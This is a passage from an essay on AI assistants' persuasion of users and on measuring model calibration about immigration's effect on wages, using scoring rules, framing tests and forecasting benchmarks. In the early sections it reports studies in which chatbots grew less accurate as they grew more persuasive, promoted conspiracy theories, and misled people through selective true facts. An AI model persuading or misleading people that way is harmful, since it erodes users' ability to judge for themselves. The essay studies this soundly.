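This is encouraging for the "bought" part of the first user's claim, which is a small conspiracy theory, but it is a much weaker guide to the rest. Nearly all the theories in these experiments were false, so the AI had a correct answer to argue for. There is no agreed answer on dropouts' wages, and an assistant that persuaded the first user that the effect is zero would have replaced one unjustified certainty with another.

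### How chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average.

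The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. With the combination of methods the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people more. More likely, a model trying to produce as many supporting facts as possible runs out of good ones and starts making false claims.

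Later experiments support the idea that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems shifted people's views 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. A 120-word answer about wages is therefore less likely to overwhelm a user than a 300-word one, even if both are accurate.

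Accuracy alone doesn't prevent an AI from misleading people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. In their first experiment, which used a version without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants also rated the model as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, when it argued for the theory.

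Telling the standard version to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points but didn't eliminate it, even though only about 6% of the claims were then clearly false. The model could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. That would be much easier with wages, because each side has real studies to cite.

### When does informing become persuading?

One answer is that an assistant informs users when it chooses the facts they need to judge the question, and persuades them when it chooses facts that will sway them. A practical test is to compare its answers to two users who are sure of opposite views, since an assistant that only informs would give both the same evidence.

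An assistant would pass that test even if it told everybody about Card's study and nobody about Borjas's, so it should also consider whether users would feel misled if they later read the rest of the literature. Some of Haaland and Roth's participants might feel misled if they signed a petition because of Card's result and then learned that other economists had found large losses for dropouts in the same city.

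The other answer is that there is no clear line between informing and persuading, because information persuades people most. An assistant with a billion users will shift opinion on immigration by answering accurately, whatever its developer intends. People who take this view may want an assistant to answer what users ask but not correct remarks they make in passing.

I think the first answer is right about what to include. Saying nothing about "bought" also affects what the user believes, since people may reasonably take silence as agreement. But the assistant should stop where the second answer does, because it can produce evidence far faster than anyone can check it. It should make its correction once, briefly and with links to the studies. If the user simply repeats the claim, the assistant can, without trying to win the argument, restate its conclusion in a sentence and ask what the user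 has seen that points the other way.

Some users will leave for a chatbot that agrees with them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one on their own side. A developer may lose some customers if its assistant doesn't take their side, but an assistant that agreed just to keep them would only be telling them what they already believed.

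## How can calibration be measured when there is no agreed answer?

An assistant can give every user the same account of immigration and wages and still sound far too sure of it, or not sure enough. Testers can't directly count how often its confident claims about immigration's effect on dropouts' wages are true, because economists haven't agreed on the answer. They can use five substitutes for an agreed answer: the results of new studies, the spread of published estimates, polls of economists, later official figures, and the model's own consistency. A model could do well on any one of these and still be badly calibrated about wages, so it makes sense to use several.

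### Two scores that need an outcome

*Calibration error* is the average gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right. The tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten, and calculates

Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share correct − average confidence|

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

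A forecaster can have a low calibration error without knowing much. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The *Brier score* also rewards knowing which days will be wet. For one claim it is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Lower scores are better. A model that says 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. If the real probability is *q*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A model therefore can't improve its average score by exaggerating or by hedging, which makes this a *proper scoring rule*.

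Both formulas need to know whether the claim was true.

### Studies the model hasn't seen

One way to get an outcome to check a model's answers against is to ask it to predict the results of a study it could not have read. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave six models researchers' registered study plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026.

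The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its average squared error was 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 0.040, and predicting the average result of the other papers would have scored 0.035. Each model also gave a range that should have contained the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, but those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model tested, did so only 65% of the time. The models also tended to give wider ranges for the results where their predictions were further off.

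This is good evidence that recent models can judge their uncertainty about economic research, but immigration is probably harder. Nearly all of Vivalt's papers were randomized experiments. Nobody assigns immigrants to cities at random, so results on immigration depend more on how researchers choose their comparison groups. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions Vivalt drew from the plans had a close enough match in the published results, and well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, a 2025 review, cites research in which models predicted economic field experiments fairly well but had blind spots on sensitive subjects such as ethnicity.

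Special training can improve some predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual answers from 210 past experiments. In studies it had never seen, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than before the training. This doesn't show that training would improve predictions about wages, which depend on what employers do rather than what people say in experiments.

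A study's result is also only an estimate. Suppose a model predicts that wages will fall by 0.1%, and the study finds a fall of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.4. The squared error is 0.16, equal to the square of the standard error, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss by that much on average. Vivalt therefore subtracts the squared standard error, which cut Astra's average squared error from 0.024 to 0.015 on the questions where a standard error was available. This corrects for chance error but not for flaws in the study's design. If a study counts the wrong people as low-skilled, a model still loses points for a correct forecast.

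### The spread of published estimates

A tester can use existing studies instead of waiting for new ones. The model predicts an estimate drawn at random from a meta-analysis, and the tester scores the prediction against the meta-analysis's estimates.

In the largest meta-analysis of immigration and wages, 1,623 of the 2,712 estimates sorted by sign are negative, or about 60%. If a new estimate is negative with probability 0.6, these are the average Brier scores for three answers:

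| Stated probability that the estimate is negative | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² | 0.36 |

The score penalizes false certainty heavily and false balance only slightly. It would take nearly 400 independent estimates for the score gap between 0.50 and 0.60 to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 30 for the gap between 0.95 and 0.60.

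The meta-analysis has 2,992 estimates, far more than 400, but they aren't independent. They come from 88 studies, one of which supplies 284 and another only two. Estimates from the same study share data and methods, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the correlation between any two estimates from the same study is 0.5, the average study's 34 estimates carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the full set carries about as much as 170. A tester should at least give every study the same weight, as Vivalt does with papers. The counts that Nedoncelle and colleagues report imply that at least 62 of the 88 studies contain both negative and positive estimates, so a tester who wants one sign per study needs a rule for choosing it.

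Scoring the size of the effect helps more. The *continuous ranked probability score* extends the Brier score to quantities. The model gives a probability for every possible size, and its score is

average |*X* − *x*| − ½ × average |*X* − *X*′|

Here *x* is the actual result, and *X* and *X*′ are two values drawn independently from the model's forecast. The first term penalizes forecasts far from the result. Without the second term, a model would score best by putting all its probability on one number, however unsure it was.

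The next table compares four forecasts of a wage effect, measured as the percent change in wages for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share. The example uses an invented distribution of results, a bell curve with a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.5, in which about 62% of results are negative.

| Forecast | Average Brier score for the sign | Average score for the size |
|---|---|---|
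| Matches the real spread | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Half the probability on a 2% fall, half on no effect | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Right average, but a spread ten times too narrow | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Average and spread both ten times too large | 0.24 | 1.33 |

An assistant that quotes only two economists, one who finds heavy losses and one who finds none, implies a forecast split between a 2% fall and no effect. That forecast's sign score is almost perfect, but its size score is more than twice as bad as it should be. The forecast that is ten times too large gets the same sign score as the correct one.

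Scoring predictions of effect size only makes sense if all the estimates use the same units. Nedoncelle and colleagues could express 2,750 of their estimates, from 78 studies, as semi-elasticities, which range from −3.6 to 3.1. Even these estimates mix relative effects with total effects. A model can closely match their spread just by reproducing what economists tend to publish.

### Polls of economists

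A model can also predict how a panel of economists will answer a question. If the Clark Center polled its panel again on low-skilled immigration, a tester could first have the model forecast what shares would agree, disagree or be uncertain, then score the forecast against the results. A forecast of 95% agreement would score badly if the panel were split.

The share of economists who agree with a claim should not be treated as the probability that the claim is true. If every economist on a panel thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, all of them might tick "agree", and the share would be 100% although none of them is anywhere near certain. Panels also repeat each other's errors and rarely revisit a question. A poll is therefore a fair test of whether an assistant describes economists' opinions correctly, but a poor way to check its confidence about wages.

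### Later official figures

Some questions about immigration get an answer, or at least a better estimate, within a year or two. In January 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) put net migration (arrivals minus departures) at 2.7 million in 2024 and 1.3 million in the year to June 2025. It projected about 321,000 for the following year. AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), which economists at the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings published on December 1, puts the figure for calendar 2026 between −890,000 and −340,000. In January, the same economists still thought the figure could be positive, according to Brown's *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (2026).

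A tester could have asked a model in January how likely net migration was to be negative in 2026, and could score the answer fairly soon. Revisions to the migration figures also show how uncertain a model should have been about the first estimate.

The tester has to say in advance which data release will count. Kolko explains in *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates* that the government's monthly household survey had to remove 724,000 people from its population base when the Census Bureau lowered its population estimates. A change like that can make the survey show fewer workers even if nobody has lost a job.

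The bigger limitation is that official figures count people and dollars but don't measure how immigration affects wages. They can show how much roofers earned in 2026, but not how much they would have earned if another million immigrants had come. A model that predicts migration and payrolls perfectly may still be wrong about how migration affects payrolls.

### Consistency and framing

Researchers can sometimes show that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If it gives a 70% chance that immigration lowers dropouts' pay and a 45% chance that it doesn't, the two add up to 115%, so at least one must be too high. Similarly, "pay falls by more than 1%" can't be more likely than "pay falls".

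*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent in this way, but notes that calibration also requires an outside source of truth. A model that always gives a 95% chance of a loss and a 5% chance of no loss is consistent, but it is far more confident than the present evidence justifies.

Consistency is more useful for detecting slant. In a *framing test*, the tester asks for the probability of one precisely defined claim after two opposing introductions. One might mention "cheap foreign labor flooding in" and the other "hard-working newcomers filling shortages". The result is

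average of (*p* after the restrictionist wording − *p* after the pro-immigration wording)

If the model gives 68% after the first wording and 51% after the second, the difference for that claim is 17 points. Neither phrase is evidence about wages, so the difference should be close to zero. The tester should also report the average absolute difference across claims, since shifts in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. Models' answers vary a little even with identical prompts, so the differences have to be compared with those between repeated runs. In Vivalt's study, forecasts from repeated runs had correlations between 0.90 and 0.99.

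This test compares what a model believes after hearing from each side, whereas developers' paired prompts compare how well it argues for each. The test should also vary whether the claim comes from the user or the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that six open models were more confident in an answer to a multiple-choice question when it was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. The average gap was 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure of confidence. An assistant that has told a user that immigration lowers wages may therefore become more confident in that claim merely because it has stated it.

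### A test for political direction

A model can be overconfident about everything without favoring either side. To separate the two problems, a tester can sort claims by who would welcome them and calculate

average (*p* − *y*) for claims welcome to restrictionists − average (*p* − *y*) for claims welcome to supporters of immigration

Suppose a model gives the restrictionists' claims an average probability of 55%, and 50% of them turn out to be true. It gives the supporters' claims an average of 70%, and 55% turn out to be true. It has overstated the first group by 5 points and the second by 15. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −10 points, a lean toward supporters of immigration. If the model had overstated both groups by 15 points, the result would be zero. The economic benchmark that compared pro-government with pro-market results measured accuracy, which can't separate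 a lean from general overconfidence in this way.

Claims are easy to find. Gooding (2026), in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*, quotes Vice President JD Vance's prediction that deporting people who compete for jobs will "raise wages for middle-class Americans", and David Bier of the Cato Institute, who expects larger deficits and higher prices. Equitable Growth's *Economic research shows immigration is good for U.S. workers* argues that less immigration lowers native-born workers' wages. Before using these claims, the tester has to restate each one to specify a group, place, period and number. Ideally, people on both sides would sort the claims before anyone knows the outcomes.

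The test should not include both a claim and its opposite. If the model is consistent, its error on "wages rise" is exactly the reverse of its error on "wages don't rise", so including both doubles the apparent lean without adding evidence. The test also needs around 200 independent claims on each side for a 10-point gap to reach twice its standard error.

### Turning prose into numbers

Assistants rarely give probabilities unless someone asks. They write "probably" or "there is little evidence that", so a tester has to turn such phrases into numbers.

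The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Another is to make it choose from a list of words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven, from "very low" to "very high", and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1. That makes "very high" equal to certainty, which most speakers wouldn't intend, so a wrong answer given with "very high" confidence receives the largest possible penalty.

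*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead treats each phrase as a range. A model writes 20 sentences containing the phrase, and a model guided by human ratings rates how confident each one sounds. The ratings show how much the meaning of "likely", for example, varies from one sentence to another. This works best if each sentence has only one such phrase, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly write that way without being told to.

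Counting words takes less effort but is much cruder. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one list of hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps", and another of words that express certainty, such as "clearly" and "obviously". It ignores words that come just after "not" or another negation. The lists were made for moral dilemmas and would misclassify some statements about immigration and wages. "Economists clearly disagree" would count as certainty, and "immigrants who may work legally" as doubt.

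For an assistant that the public uses, the most relevant measure is probably how likely readers think a claim is after reading the answer. A tester could show people the answer and then ask them how likely it is that immigration lowers dropouts' pay. If the model gives 60% when asked for a number but its readers estimate 85%, the prose conveys too much certainty, even though the 60% may be reasonable.

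### What training does to stated confidence

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' hedges are often miscalibrated and don't reliably reflect their internal confidence. For example, a model may write "I think" before a claim it would almost always get right, but omit the phrase when it is guessing.

Part of the cause is post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after post-training, using the probabilities the models assigned to multiple-choice answers. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average calibration error also rose, from about 6 points to 22. These are fairly small, older models, and Vivalt's results suggest that the leading models now do much better, at least when asked for a range.

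*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a likely reason for poor calibration. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers rewards a model for being correct, regardless of its stated confidence. A lucky guess stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as a careful correct answer. Newer methods add a proper scoring rule to the reward, which penalizes confident mistakes. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training didn't reduce the accuracy of the model's reasoning, and most of the remaining errors came with low stated confidence.

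Models may already contain the information needed to state their confidence accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to follow that signal reduced calibration error considerably.

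All these methods train models on questions with known answers. None of this research tests whether a model trained to be honest about its chances of being right on trivia also becomes more careful about immigration and wages. That seems plausible, but a trivia question has one right answer that the model either knows or doesn't, while the wage question is hard because good studies conflict.

### Biased studies and remembered ones

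The most serious objection to the first two substitutes is that a model can score very well by predicting the results of biased studies. Suppose a shared flaw makes every study understate dropouts' wage losses by 0.3 percentage points. A model that predicts each new study's result exactly will be wrong about wages by 0.3 points every time, but it will score better than a model that corrects for the flaw.

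No scoring rule can fix this, but a tester can expose the problem by asking for two forecasts, one of the study's reported result and one of the true effect. Only the first can be scored. If the second differs, the model should be able to give a reason, such as low-paid natives leaving the area and dropping out of the sample. A tester can also partly remedy the problem by giving extra attention to studies without the suspected flaw, such as those that follow individual workers.

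The other objection is that the model may have read the papers. All 88 studies in the wage meta-analysis date from 2023 or earlier, so a current model has probably seen many of them, along with the meta-analysis itself, and could score well from memory. Vivalt turned off web search, excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in talks or abstracts, and asked the models whether they recalled any results. They did recall some, but only from papers that Vivalt had already excluded. Even after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had predicted best, its errors stayed below those of the simple average. These precautions are careful, but predictions recorded before a study exists would not need them.

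### A test on the fall in migration

The fall in US net migration since 2024 makes such a test possible, because economists will study its effects for years and most of those studies don't exist yet.

In *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*, Cox and East (2026) compared areas where immigration arrests jumped in 2025 with areas where they didn't. They found no gain in employment for US-born workers and no sign that employers had raised wages to attract them. The paper came out in April, and GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff is April 30, so its training data may include the result. FWD.us' *The Economic Impact of Current Immigration Policies on Americans* (2026), a summary by a group that campaigns for immigration, lists several more studies. A test of the model's predictions should therefore cover only work that first appears after they are made.

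A developer or university could start by publishing a dated list of questions. One question might be how much the hourly pay of US-born adults without a high-school diploma changes over two years for each percentage point by which immigrants' share of an area's workforce falls. The answer would be a total effect on a named group. Other questions could cover employment and state and local budgets. Several models would answer each question under neutral, restrictionist and pro-immigration wordings, giving a probability for the sign of the effect and a full range for its size. They could use web search, as assistants do in practice, because the answers would not be online.

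The organizers would also need to decide beforehand which result counts. Cox and East, for example, have revised their abstract. The April version stressed harm to US-born workers in immigrant-heavy sectors, while the later one reports that fewer US-born men are at work. A sensible rule is to use one estimate per study, the main one from the first public version, and to require a standard error. The models' forecasts could then be compared with two simple ones, no effect and a rise of 0.27% (the meta-analysis average with its sign reversed), to see whether the models predict any better.

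A fall in immigration may not simply reverse the effects of a rise. Cox and East found that, in the most affected sectors, likely undocumented immigrants who stayed in the country were 4% less likely to be working, apparently because they feared arrest. If immigrants who stay also spend less, local businesses lose customers, which could lower natives' pay even if competition for jobs eases. Because of these effects, and because tariffs rose at the same time, a forecast for this episode can test calibration but provides only indirect evidence about what happens when immigrants arrive.

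The data are also unusually unreliable. FWD.us reports that 965,000 fewer US-born Americans were working in September 2026 than a year before. Government officials and restrictionist groups had earlier used the same household survey to claim that the US-born workforce was growing strongly. Cox and East warn against such headcounts, which at one point implied an implausible increase of 3 million in the native-born adult population. The questions should be about pay and employment rates instead.

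Thirty studies of this episode would provide far less evidence than 30 independent studies, because many of them will use the same survey. The test would probably take years to expose overconfidence in a model that assigns a probability of 95%, and it might never distinguish a model that assigns 50% from one that assigns 60%. The size scores should be informative sooner. The framing test doesn't depend on the outcome, so the organizers could publish its results on the day they record the predictions.
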